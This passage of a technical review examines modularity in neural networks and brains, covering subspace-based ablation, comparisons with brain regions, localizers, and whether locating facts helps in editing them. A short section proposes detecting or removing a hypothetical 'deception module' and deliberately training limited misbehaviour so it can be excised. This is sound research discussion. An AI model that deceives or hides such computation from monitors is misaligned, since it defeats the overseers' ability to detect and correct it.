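Saha and colleagues search for the subspaces that two tasks need, without first listing features. They use a matrix Q to divide a layer's activity into a block for each task and a remainder. At the first level, Q may only reorder the units. At the second, it may rotate the axes, which is enough to separate the signals A and B above. At the third, bounded linear change, Q may also stretch the space and change the angles between axes, as long as the change is reversible and not too extreme.

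Each level includes the one before it. To see what the last level adds, suppose A and B lie along directions 60 degrees apart, with u₁ = A + B/2 and u₂ = (√3/2)B. No rotation can give each signal its own axis, because rotated axes stay at right angles. But the coordinates u₁ − u₂/√3 and 2u₂/√3 equal A and B, and an experimenter can set either to zero without affecting the other.

The limit on stretching uses the condition number, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. Making two directions of equal length at an angle θ perpendicular requires a condition number of 1/tan(θ/2), which is 1 at 90 degrees, 1.7 at 60 degrees and 23 at 5 degrees. Without a limit, the search could count two almost identical directions as separate modules, even though small amounts of noise would make them indistinguishable.

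### Results in recurrent networks

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train Q so that a simple readout can do task A from the first block alone and task B from the second. They then ablate each block on new trials. Their index of double dissociation is

D = min(s_A, s_B) − max(c_A, c_B),

where s_A and s_B are the losses in accuracy on each task when its own block is missing, and c_A and c_B are the losses when the other task's block is missing. Negative values count as 0. If the tasks lose 0.60 and 0.50 without their own blocks and 0.10 and 0.05 without the other's, D is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

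Networks of 256 units were trained on 11 of the tasks from Yang and colleagues' multitask experiments. The main comparison was between two tasks that have no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear change | 0.70 | 0.47 |

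The softplus network separates the tasks at every level. It scores slightly lower for linear change than for rotation, which must be due to an imperfect search, since every rotation is also a permitted linear change. In the tanh network, ablating the units that seemed most specialised for one task harmed the other task just as much. A more thorough search over groups of units raised the index only to 0.08, far below the 0.37 from rotation.

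Another experiment used a task that Valerio Mante and colleagues had given to monkeys, in which a cue indicates whether to judge the motion or the colour of a display. In ten tanh networks, a bounded linear change separated motion from colour with an average index of 0.28, while groups of units and rotations did not separate them. Intact networks were right on about 87% of trials and guessing gives 50%, so the index could hardly have exceeded 0.37.

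| What Saha and colleagues removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

The network needs the remainder for both judgements, so even here the two tasks are only partly separate.

The same networks also show why a subspace needs a causal test. An older method finds the single direction that best predicts the strength of the motion signal. The direction it found accounted for 77% of the signal's variation, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

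### Content and style, grammar and meaning

For vision and language models, Saha and colleagues trained Q on pairs of inputs that match in one respect and differ in another. They combined 800 photographs with 800 painting styles, so that two pictures could share only a scene or only a style. One block learned to place pictures of the same scene close together, and the other did this for pictures in the same style.

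The test found each new picture's nearest neighbours in each subspace. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, a picture's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16.1 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace did, and the equivalent ratio for content was 5.3. With rotations the ratios were 7.2 and 2.6. With groups of units they were 1.1 and 1.0, so the units showed practically no division between style and content. Most other designs gave similar results, but in ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks, style and content hardly separated at any level.

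For language models, the pairs shared either meaning or grammatical structure. In Pythia-410M, the score for grammar was 0.94 with a bounded linear change, so the meaning subspace gave the correct grammatical match only 6% as often as the grammar subspace did. The score for meaning was 0.66. Groups of units scored 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning. Brain imaging studies have not separated grammar from meaning within the language network, but they have mostly tested single voxels, which are closer to units than to directions.

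These retrieval tests show what information a subspace carries, but not whether the model needs its content subspace to recognise objects or its grammar subspace to write grammatically. The networks depended little on the direction that best predicted motion, so it would be unsafe to assume that the model depends on these subspaces. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace and testing object recognition as a next step. Until somebody does this, the vision and language results show separable information, which is weaker than a functional module.

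### What a flexible search can manufacture

A sceptic could object that a search over all possible matrices has enough freedom to find separate subspaces in almost any network. The objection is correct for searches without limits. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some reversible map matches the two. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that, with unconstrained translations, "every neural network implements every algorithm."

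The problem also arises in practice. When Sutter and colleagues allowed complex nonlinear maps, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for choosing the right name in a sentence, although these models could not do the task. The map can in effect perform the computation that is missing from the network. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. This supports the decision to allow only linear changes.

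Linear searches can still mislead. Makelov and colleagues give an example with three hidden units in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). The first unit's activity equals the input x but does not affect the output. The second unit's activity is always 0, although changing it would change the output. The third carries x to the output. If the output is 2h₂ + h₃, for example, where h₂ and h₃ are the second and third units' activities, an input of 1 produces activities of 1, 0 and 1 and an output of 1.

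Suppose an experimenter removes the direction "h₁ and h₂ rise together". The activities become ½, −½ and 1, and the output falls to 0, as if the third unit were missing. The direction passes both of the usual tests, because it carries the input and removing it destroys the answer, but the intact network never uses it. The ablation changed the output by making h₂, a dormant unit, nonzero. One way to expose the illusion is to drop the part of the direction that nothing reads. That leaves h₂, and removing h₂ changes nothing because it was already 0.

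Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show how often a related problem occurs in language models. They studied a method that learns which direction to copy from one input into another to change the model's answer. For comparison, they copied all the activity at the same place, which requires no learning. Across six models, copying the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying all the activity that contained it at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one example, copying all the activity moved the answer by 9% of the full difference between the two inputs, while copying one learned direction moved it by 86%.

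Copying part of a network's activity can change the answer more than copying all of it, if the rest of the activity pushes the answer the other way. An objective that rewards large effects will pick out such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of copying all the activity, most of the excess disappeared.

Saha and colleagues ran several controls against the charge that their search creates the modules it finds:

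- **Tasks that overlap.** When one task included the other's computation, the index never rose above 0.05, even with the most favourable settings.
- **Random maps.** In the motion and colour networks, random matrices with exactly the same amounts of stretching had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned ones.
- **Shuffled answers.** Training Q on randomly reassigned answers gave an index of 0.01.
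- **Random labels.** With the content and style labels shuffled, the ratios for Swin-Base stayed close to 1.
- **Categories that cannot separate.** The method failed to separate the exact content of a picture of a digit from which digit it was, as it should, because the first determines the second.

Flexibility alone is therefore not enough to produce a dissociation. The failure with ResNets also suggests this, since the images and the search were the same as for the other networks.

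However, the search was almost certain to fail in most of these controls. Shuffled answers have no relation to the activity, and when one task includes another, removing the shared part will impair the larger task. The controls don't test whether the search would also succeed in a network that receives two independent signals but has never organised them by task. Motion and colour enter through separate inputs, and the experimenters combined content and style independently, so some of the separation could come from the data. An untrained vision network would be a useful comparison for the retrieval results.

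The controls also do not rule out dormant units, since a direction that activates one could harm one task and spare the other. It would help to copy a block from another trial as well as zeroing it. If the motion subspace represents motion, copying it from a trial with leftward motion should make the network report leftward motion, and the effect should be no larger than that of copying the whole state. The limit on stretching was also loose for some of the image maps, which had condition numbers of around 10,000, although Saha and colleagues also found separation at much lower values.

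### Whether the connections respect a subspace

A subspace might pass every ablation test and still seem a poor candidate for the word "module" if it cuts across the network's connections. But connections can respect a direction without forming clusters of units. Suppose the two units that store A and B feed back to themselves and each other:

new u₁ = 0.7u₁ + 0.2u₂ and new u₂ = 0.2u₁ + 0.7u₂

Each unit affects the other, but the same weights give new A = 0.9A and new B = 0.5B, so the two signals evolve independently. A method that clusters units by connection strength could not detect this separation, but rewriting the weights in the rotated coordinates would show two separate blocks.

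The activation function acts on units, not on directions, so it can mix signals that are stored along rotated directions. With A = 1 and B = 2, the activities are 2.12 and −0.71. A ReLU turns the second into 0, and the next layer then receives 1.5 for both A and B. Tanh leaves small values almost unchanged, so signals along rotated directions can pass through it with little mixing. This may partly explain why the tanh networks had modules that did not line up with units, whereas softplus, which resembles ReLU, tended to produce modules made of units. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues more generally that only some layers have a "privileged basis", which encourages features to line up with units.

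Subspaces also lack some of the advantages that modules have in a brain. Saha and colleagues note that dedicated neurons save wiring, because a later area that needs one function has to connect only to those neurons. To read a subspace that spans a whole population, the area may have to connect to every neuron in it. Injuries destroy neurons, so a stroke in a population that carries two functions in different subspaces would probably impair both. The selective deficits of patients such as DY and CK are therefore evidence that the impaired and spared functions depend on separate groups of neurons, not just on rotated subspaces of one population.

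A subspace of an artificial network can reasonably be called a functional module if one task needs it and another does not. The recurrent networks meet that standard for a few pairs of tasks, subject to the doubts about dormant units. The stronger claim that the network processes the tasks separately also requires evidence from the weights. Researchers could rewrite a trained network's recurrent weights in Q's coordinates and measure how much connection strength runs between the blocks. Wang already compares directions in this way to map which attention heads can communicate through the residual stream.

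## Whether the resemblance to the brain shows a general principle

A network can have functional modules, whether they consist of units or of directions, without being much like a brain. Researchers who call a network "brain-like" may be making any of four claims:

- It has specialised parts, so that some tasks can fail separately.
- It groups tasks as the brain does, so that tasks that share a brain region also share units.
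- Its parts respond to inputs in the same way as the corresponding brain regions.
- Its parts have a similar arrangement in space.

A network can meet one of these standards and fail another. Several of the self-supervised vision networks described earlier had units that preferred faces to objects, but unlike the fusiform face area, those units did not prefer cartoon faces. A network's responses can also match those of a brain region when the network has no specialised parts, because researchers usually test the match with a weighted sum of units from a whole layer. That sum can imitate the region even if no group of units corresponds to it.

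### The argument from convergence

Michalowski (2022), in *An optimized solution for face recognition*, quotes Kanwisher on why the brain has a separate system for faces: "because that is what an optimized solution looks like." Dobs and colleagues based this view on their networks for faces and objects. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* extends it to language and reasoning. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

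1. Human brains divide their work among specialised parts.
2. Artificial networks divide their work in the same way, although different pressures shaped them.
3. If a trait arises independently under different pressures, it probably reflects what the systems have in common, which here is the tasks.
4. Specialisation is therefore a general solution to those tasks and not an accident of biology.

Biologists reason similarly about echolocation, which evolved separately in bats and whales. Han and colleagues consider specialisation a good candidate for a general principle because it varies so little between people. Almost every healthy brain has the same broad divisions, although some people have their language network in the right hemisphere with no apparent disadvantage. Children who lose a whole hemisphere to surgery can also develop close to normally.

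Studying brains alone cannot easily show why they specialise. Neural activity uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, so a brain saves energy if most of its neurons are silent at any moment. Giving each kind of task its own neurons is one way to do this. Training an ordinary language model does not penalise active neurons. If such models specialise anyway, pressure to save energy is not necessary for specialisation. This is the most secure part of the argument, because a single counterexample establishes it. It does not show whether energy mattered in the evolution of brains, or what causes specialisation in networks.

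### Interference between tasks

Han and colleagues suggest that the cause is interference. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to narrow down the suspects, guess their motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window, while following the grammar. These calculations can interfere with one another. For example, if a unit adds two signals, 3 and 1 give the same sum as 1 and 3, so later layers cannot distinguish the two cases from that sum.

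Tasks can also interfere during learning. Let g_A be the gradient for task A, a list of how fast A's loss rises as each weight increases, and let g_B be the same for task B. A small training step on task A changes the weights by −ηg_A, where η is the step size, and changes B's loss by approximately

ΔL_B ≈ −η(g_A · g_B).

The dot product multiplies the two entries for each weight and adds the results. Suppose task A's gradient is g_A = (2, 1) and the learning rate is η = 0.1. If g_B = (−1, 1), the dot product is −1, and a training step on A raises B's loss by 0.1. If g_B = (1, 1), the dot product is 3, and the same step lowers B's loss by 0.3. Tasks that depend on different weights have a dot product of zero, so training on one doesn't change the other's loss. Interference could therefore explain why related tasks share neurons while unrelated ones do not.

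However, tasks can share units without interfering. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) also have a dot product of zero, although both tasks use both weights. Similarly, two units can carry two signals in different directions without mixing them. The account therefore predicts that tasks will be separable, but not that each will have its own neurons.

Han and colleagues also did not vary the amount of interference to see whether specialisation changed. The recurrent networks with twenty tasks fit their account poorly, because they had more mixed units when they learned tasks one after another, which is when the risk of overwriting is greatest. However, that training also protected important weights.

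### Why hard tasks might have few solutions

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) provides the strongest theoretical support for attributing convergence to the tasks. It starts from the idea that fewer networks can solve a hard task than an easy one, so any two that solve a hard task are more likely to be alike.

They distinguish two kinds of likeness between layers. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, converts the activity of one into the activity of the other. They are strongly aligned if their individual units correspond, apart from a change of scale. For example, if one layer has units z₁ and z₂ and another has units z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, the layers are weakly aligned but not strongly aligned, because their individual units do not correspond.

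This difference matters once a ReLU is applied. The first layer's output then bends where z₁ or z₂ crosses zero, and the second layer's bends where their sum or difference does. A linear map cannot move a bend. If the next layers are also weakly aligned, and the networks use these bends, the units must already correspond. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the share of matching units is then at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the fewest nonlinear units a network of that design needs to solve the task. For example, if the task needs at least 60 nonlinear units and the layer has 100 units, at least 60% of them must match.

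A second theorem covers minimal networks, which have no redundant units. If two such networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, strong alignment spreads back through the earlier layers for all but a vanishingly small set of weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

The theorems don't establish whether brains and trained networks meet these conditions, and there is reason to doubt it. Language models have backups for missing components, and people often recover quickly from small injuries to the language network, so neither system seems minimal. The theorems also reveal little about specialisation, because two networks could match unit for unit even if every unit served every task. In transformers, the correspondence holds inside the attention heads and MLP layers but not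 in the residual stream, where the sentence localizer was used to look for language units.

### How independent the networks are

Researchers disagree about whether the brain has specialised parts for processing faces and language. The effects of brain damage show that the brain has some specialisation, but comparing how the brain and a network group tasks requires an agreed list of the brain's groups.

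A more serious problem is that networks and brains are not independent. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that systems resemble each other where the constraints on them overlap. Vision networks learn from photographs people took, often sorted into categories people named, and their designs borrow features of the brain such as a hierarchy of layers. The resemblance to human brains may therefore come from the narrow range of networks that researchers have tested.

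The objection is stronger for language models, which learn mostly from text that people wrote. If people write about quarrels and arithmetic in different ways, a model may learn that division from the text. The resemblance would then be weaker evidence of a general principle than echolocation in bats and whales, which evolved independently.

Experiments with other kinds of images suggest that the resemblance depends partly on the training data. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) reports that networks become more similar to the brain when they are larger, train for longer and see images closer to what people normally see. Networks trained on satellite or biological images resembled the brain only partly, in early visual areas. Areas selective for faces or scenes come later in visual processing.

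*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) offers evidence for the opposing view. In both language and vision, models that performed better also had more brain-like activity, and during training the similarity to the brain rose before performance did. This would make sense if the tasks drove the convergence. But Bosch and colleagues cite work in which better performance did not bring a closer match to the brain. All of these studies compare responses, so they do not directly test whether different parts of a network perform different functions.

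Defenders can also reply that human text does not determine which neurons a model uses, since the two mixture-of-experts models trained on the same text divided their work differently. But that result is a problem for the third premise, because it means the division depends on more than the task.

The result also depends on the choice of tasks. Han and colleagues picked their 46 tasks to represent four known brain networks, so they could confirm or fail to find that division but were unlikely to discover a different one. However, the sorting algorithm used only the overlap between neurons and could have grouped the tasks by format instead. A stronger test would select tasks without reference to the brain and then use the trained network's divisions to predict the brain's.

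### Divisions with no known brain region

Food came close to being such a test, because the result in networks came before the evidence from brains. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, then identified two food-selective regions in data from eight people, adding to the evidence from Khosla and colleagues. Ritchie and colleagues, who think the responses to food are partly responses to graspable objects, point out that three studies of food used the same set of brain scans. None of the three reported selectivity for tools, although the photographs included scissors and kitchen utensils.

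Cars are a harder case because most people have no known brain region specialized for them. One possible explanation is that the networks had much more practice with cars than most people do. Bosch and colleagues cite evidence that experience with reading or Pokémon can also produce new functional regions in the brain.

If practice determines which parts form, the usual set of brain regions partly reflects experiences that most people share. The principle also becomes harder to test if a missing region can always be explained by too little practice. Researchers could avoid this problem by using the gradients of two tasks early in training to predict whether a network will later handle them in separate parts.

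Selectivity can also arise without training on any task. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes earlier work that found number-selective units in networks with random weights, similar to the face-selective units that Baek and colleagues reported. A preference for faces or numbers shared by networks and the brain is therefore weak evidence that a shared task produced it.

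### Language models tuned to one domain

Two studies from 2026 compare responses more directly. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made six versions of a language model, each an "expert" in one area: sensory, spatial, numerical, social or abstract content, or reasoning. They made the experts either with an instruction in the prompt or by fine-tuning, which is further training on text from one domain. They used three base models and brain scans of 62 people who listened to stories or read short passages.

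For each expert, the researchers fitted a linear map from the model's activity to the brain's, then tested its predictions on new text. For each brain region, they ranked the six experts by how well each predicted activity inside the region relative to outside it. Their main score subtracts the average rank of the matching experts from 3.5, the average rank expected by chance. If the matching experts ranked 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 3 in their own regions, the average would be 2 and the score 1.5.

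The score was above zero in all 18 combinations of base model, method and set of scans, and significantly so in 12. In the clearest case, a prompted Llama model, every region's own expert ranked first or second. Fine-tuning on text in styles without cognitive content, such as pirate English, changed the model nearly four times as much, but the changes did not line up with the brain regions. Giving the model only a domain's vocabulary usually worked less well than telling it to be an expert, though for one base model it worked as well or better on both sets of stories.

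The effects were consistent but tiny. Averaged over all 62 people, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity was about 0.001 higher for the matching expert than for the other experts. On the largest set of scans, specialising Llama barely changed how accurately it predicted activity across the whole brain.

Sourati and colleagues suggest that specialisation brings out structure already present in the model, because prompting, which changes no weights, works about as well as fine-tuning. But they compared whole models after steering them towards a domain. A model steered towards the social domain could match the brain's social regions better because all its activity shifts towards information about people, even if it has no separate part for social reasoning.

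### A map that needs an extra training term

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, studied spatial arrangement. Their model, Topo-Omni, is a modified version of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which accepts video, sound and text. They gave every unit a fixed position on a flat sheet and fine-tuned the model to minimise

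L = L_task + αL_spatial.

L_task keeps the answers close to those of the original model. L_spatial compares the correlation between two units' activities with how close together the units are, so it is low when neighbours respond alike. The constant α sets the weight of L_spatial.

After fine-tuning, standard localizers identified clusters selective for faces, scenes, speech, language and reasoning about other minds. Across ten kinds of video, the responses of the face cluster correlated at 0.88 with those of the fusiform face area. The correlations for scenes and written words were about 0.6 and not statistically significant. Suppressing the 10% of units in the vision component that were most selective for faces reduced face identification almost to zero but left identification of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact.

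The training used no brain data or category labels, but the map did not arise spontaneously, because the spatial term explicitly rewards neighbouring units for responding alike. The designers also chose the relative positions of the components for vision, sound and language. Even so, the sheet has no hemispheres or folds, and its map of the visual field lacks some features of the brain's map.

A version of Topo-Omni fine-tuned without the spatial term matched the response profiles of human brain regions about as well as Topo-Omni did. In 11 of 12 visual regions, Topo-Omni predicted brain activity no better or worse than this version or the original model. The spatial term therefore seems to arrange selective units more than it creates them. AlKhamissi and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for the pressure to keep connections short, which affects brains but not ordinary networks. This pressure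 could explain why the brain's face neurons lie side by side, which Dobs and colleagues could not explain with units that have no location.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the model to look for brain regions that nobody had described. They grouped video clips by the model's activity, then compared the groups with brain scans of people watching the same videos. The method recovered the known response to faces. It also pointed to areas, mainly in the prefrontal cortex, that responded more to animals or to natural landscapes. Both findings come from a single set of scans, and nobody has tested whether disrupting these areas affects how people perceive animals or landscapes.

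## Whether looking for dedicated regions helps interpretability

Interpretability researchers want to explain a network's behaviour, check whether it will stay safe in untested situations, and change it when it goes wrong. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the mechanistic branch of the field aims to understand the computations behind a network's capabilities.

Modules would make a network easier to interpret. Filan and colleagues point out that each part of a modular system can be studied separately and the findings combined to understand the whole. Salatiello writes such a system as f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …), where each m is a module and φ combines their outputs. In a network of 1,000 units without modules, any of the 499,500 pairs of units might interact in a way that matters. If the network instead has ten modules of 100 units that affect one another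 only through their outputs, there are 49,500 pairs of units within modules and 45 pairs of modules to consider, about a tenth as many.

Studying modules separately saves effort only if they work largely on their own. If one module behaves differently whenever another is active, studying it in isolation gives the wrong idea of what it does in the complete network. Independent modules should also make a network easier to change. Salatiello notes that engineers can remove unneeded parts of a modular design or replace parts with better ones.

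Some AI safety researchers make a more ambitious argument from neuroscience. Brains and artificial networks both learn by adjusting very large numbers of connections, so knowledge of brains is a reasonable starting point for predictions about networks. Neuroscientists have linked many skills to particular brain regions without explaining how those regions work, and knowing where to look has made later research easier. Interpretability researchers might likewise find which parts of a network handle a skill before they can explain how those parts work.

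For safety, finding the right region might be enough. If a model had a module for deception, fairly crude measurements could reveal when the module was active, even if nobody could decode what it was doing. Researchers could also set the module's weights to zero, then retrain the model to recover any useful abilities it had lost. It might make sense to train a model to misbehave in limited ways, so that it develops a module for misbehaviour that researchers can remove.

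Researchers have less need to begin with large regions in a network than in a human brain, because in a network they can record every unit, change any weight and rerun the same input exactly, none of which is possible with a brain. Looking for a deception module also assumes that deception is the kind of thing a network would have a module for. Deceiving someone requires language, planning and an idea of what the other person believes, but so does honest conversation. "Deception" may be like *Donkey Kong* on the microprocessor, a category that matters to people but does not correspond to any single part.

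### Labels that come from selectivity

A researcher who expects a network to have a dedicated region for reasoning about other minds can run a localizer, collect the units that respond most to stories about beliefs, and call them "theory of mind units". In an ordinary network, there is no independent way to check whether that name is right. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, could check because they ran localizers on MiCRo, a language model they had divided into specialized parts themselves. Each layer of MiCRo has four experts, which they trained for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. For each localizer, they identified which experts contained the most selective 10% of the model's units.

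In MiCRo, the localizer based on difficult arithmetic favoured the logic expert, as expected. The language localizer favoured the language expert in the early layers but the world expert in the later ones. The theory of mind localizer did not isolate the social expert very well. A researcher who did not know how MiCRo was built could therefore have mislabelled part of the world expert and overlooked much of the social expert.

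The theory of mind localizer was at a disadvantage because it relies on so few stories. It also worked better in the larger of the two models shown. The language result could even mean that the localizer is right and the expert is mislabeled, since an expert trained on world knowledge may have taken over some language processing in later layers. Removing the world expert from only those layers and testing grammar would help show whether it has.

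Defenders of localizers can also reply that a label is only a first guess that further tests can correct. Fedorenko and colleagues, for example, dropped the angular gyrus from the language network after further testing. But somebody has to run those tests, and a label such as "code units" can easily discourage them because it sounds like an explanation. Nobody would guess from that label that removing the units also damages mathematics.

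### Functions that are spread out or duplicated

People who expect one region for each function may stop looking once they have found one. Language models have backup components, and some small networks learn the same addition twice, so the first part a researcher finds may not be the only one. Checking for backups means ablating components in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. In the smallest GPT-2, testing each attention head alone takes 144 ablations, testing every pair takes 10,296, and testing every group of three takes 487,344.

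A function can also be divided among several parts that each look like a complete module. Liu and colleagues used a training method that encourages modules to teach a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The network's connections formed three separate branches. Removing one branch reduced accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the branch. Someone looking for a single addition module might have stopped at the first branch they found, since the network got most answers wrong without it.

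The branches seem to supply different pieces of evidence that the network adds together. Liu and colleagues compare the branches to voters whose majority decision corrects errors, but the comparison is not quite right, because a vote with redundancy would usually survive the loss of one voter.

Searching for modules can still be useful. Three separate branches are much easier to study than one tangled network, and a researcher can keep one part switched off while looking for the next. Expecting not to find modules can also cause mistakes. A researcher who assumed every language task uses the whole model would have had no reason to look for the separation between grammar and reasoning that Han and colleagues found.

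### Finding a fact and changing it

People who hope to remove dangerous abilities by locating them in a model assume that finding where the model stores something also shows where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with individual facts.

They found the facts with a method called causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the intact model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the experimenters add random noise to the representation of "Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then run the noisy version again but restore the original activity of a few neighbouring layers at one token. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

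E = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_intact − p_noisy)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.4, E would be 0.399/0.922, or about 0.43. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues changed facts using ROME, a method that alters the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Kevin Meng and colleagues, who introduced ROME, had picked an early layer partly because causal tracing pointed there on average. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should work best on a fact when it edits a layer with a large tracing effect for that fact.

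Hase and colleagues tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already produced correctly. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts appeared to be outside the layers usually edited, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing the usual layers still changed them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effects raised this only to 94.8%.

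In further experiments with four editing methods and five different goals, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. These results largely answer the objection that tracing had almost nothing to predict because ROME achieved an average of 99% of the largest possible change at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer except the last.

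One of those goals was to erase a fact by making the right answer less likely. This resembles unlearning, in which developers try to make a model lose private or dangerous knowledge. Tracing did not usefully predict where erasure would work either. Tracing helped most with an artificial goal designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to restore the right answer when the input was noisy. Even there, it improved the prediction by only about 3 points.

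Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at other layers. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If this is correct, an edit may change the model's answer but leave the original information in place. A developer who tested only the answer would wrongly conclude that the edit had removed the information.

The result also weakens a common way of supporting claims about location, which is to identify a component, edit it and treat the expected change in behaviour as confirmation. If the same edit would have worked almost anywhere, its success provides little evidence about that component. Researchers would need to show that equally careful edits elsewhere work less well.

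Finding components can still be useful despite these results. Causal tracing helped reveal the importance of MLP layers at the last token of a subject's name, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. The experiments also covered only short English statements of fact in two older models. An ability such as arithmetic might behave differently from a single fact, and the neurons that Han and colleagues identified did predict which tasks would suffer from interference. Knowing where damage will disrupt an ability is useful, but a lasting change may need to be made elsewhere.

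### Modules that do not line up with units

Expecting regions also encourages people to search for groups of units, although some tasks are separable only as directions in the network's activity. Networks often solve the remainder problem, for example, by arranging their representations of the numbers in a ring. In earlier work on ordinary networks, researchers had to use statistics to find new axes in the activity before they could see such a ring. In the network that Liu and colleagues trained, the rings already lined up with individual units.

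Liu and colleagues think the reason is probably their penalty on the absolute size of the weights. This penalty depends on the choice of axes. The pair of weights (1, 0) has a penalty of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a penalty of 1.41. A penalty on the squares of the weights would be 1 in both cases. Penalising absolute size therefore favours putting a feature on one unit over spreading it across two.

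Someone searching an ordinary network for "ring units" could find none and wrongly conclude that the network had no ring. Units are still a sensible place to start, because there are fewer ways to group units than to choose directions, and a very flexible search can produce modules that the network does not use. But a failed search among units is not evidence that two functions are inseparable.

### Training only the relevant parts

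Knowing where a model keeps a skill could also help developers improve that skill by letting them fine-tune only the relevant parts. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) tested this in three versions of Llama with about 7 billion parameters each. Its "modules" were the models' existing weight matrices, such as one of those in a layer's attention component.

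They started with 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and used ChatGPT to list the skills that up to 100 questions in each set required. For each set, they also pruned the model and recorded what share of each matrix survived. The link between a skill and a matrix was

link = n₁b₁ + n₂b₂ + … + n₁₇₄b₁₇₄,

where n is the number of questions in a set that need the skill, and b is the matrix's importance for that set. The importance is the share of its weights that survived pruning, scaled down if pruning changed the model's accuracy. An algorithm then sorted matrices with similar skills into communities.

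Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned the community of weight matrices that matched a set of skills and, for comparison, a random group of the same size. The matched community's weights changed more, but fine-tuning it gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Fine-tuning all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. The researchers conclude that language models resemble the human brain less than they resemble the brains of birds and small mammals, whose specialised parts depend heavily on one another.

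A simpler explanation is that the communities matched the model's skills poorly. Two skills that always appear together in the same question sets get the same pattern of links, even if the model uses different units for them. Weight matrices are also very large, so one could easily contain units for several skills. The results are good evidence against using these communities to guide fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence about whether smaller modules exist.

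Random groups may also do well even when skills have definite locations, because fine-tuning can build a new route to the right answer, much as an edit to one layer can override a fact stored in another. So the region a model currently uses for a skill is not necessarily the best place to train that skill further.

### Building modules in

Researchers who train their own networks can try to create modules instead of hoping to find them. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability methods, distinguishes "hard" modularity, in which the architecture has separate parts, from softer forms in which the parts are connected but compete for information.

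Filan and colleagues tried two ways to encourage clusters without changing the architecture. One was a penalty on the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, the matrix used in spectral clustering. A low second eigenvalue means the network is easy to divide into two groups, a low third means it is easy to divide into three, and a low fourth into four. In the four-unit example with two strong pairs, the second eigenvalue is about 0.18, the same as the n-cut, and it would fall to 0 if the weak connections between the pairs disappeared.

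The penalty reduced the average n-cut of small pruned networks from 7.11 to 5.51, and 7 of 10 networks scored lower than all their shuffles, compared with 4 of 10 without the penalty. Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, which Filan and colleagues describe as a small loss, although the share of images misclassified rose by more than half. In unpruned networks, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but the penalised networks were harder to divide than their shuffles on average (an n-cut of 8.93 against 8.14).

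Their other method changes only the starting weights. It gives each hidden unit one of c random tags, then multiplies the weights between units with different tags by β and those between units with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1). With c = 10 and β = 0.6, these factors are 0.6 and 4.6. About nine-tenths of connections join different tags, so the average size of the weights stays the same (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1). The method made perceptrons easier to divide with no loss of accuracy, but it had much less effect on convolutional networks.

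Neither experiment measured whether people could understand the resulting networks more easily. The n-cut is easy to calculate and optimise, but a low value does not guarantee that the network's parts will make sense to a person, and clusters in other networks had mostly not matched separate functions.

Brain-inspired modular training, the method Liu and colleagues used for the remainder problem, gives clearer results on small tasks. It assigns every unit a position and makes long connections expensive, by minimising

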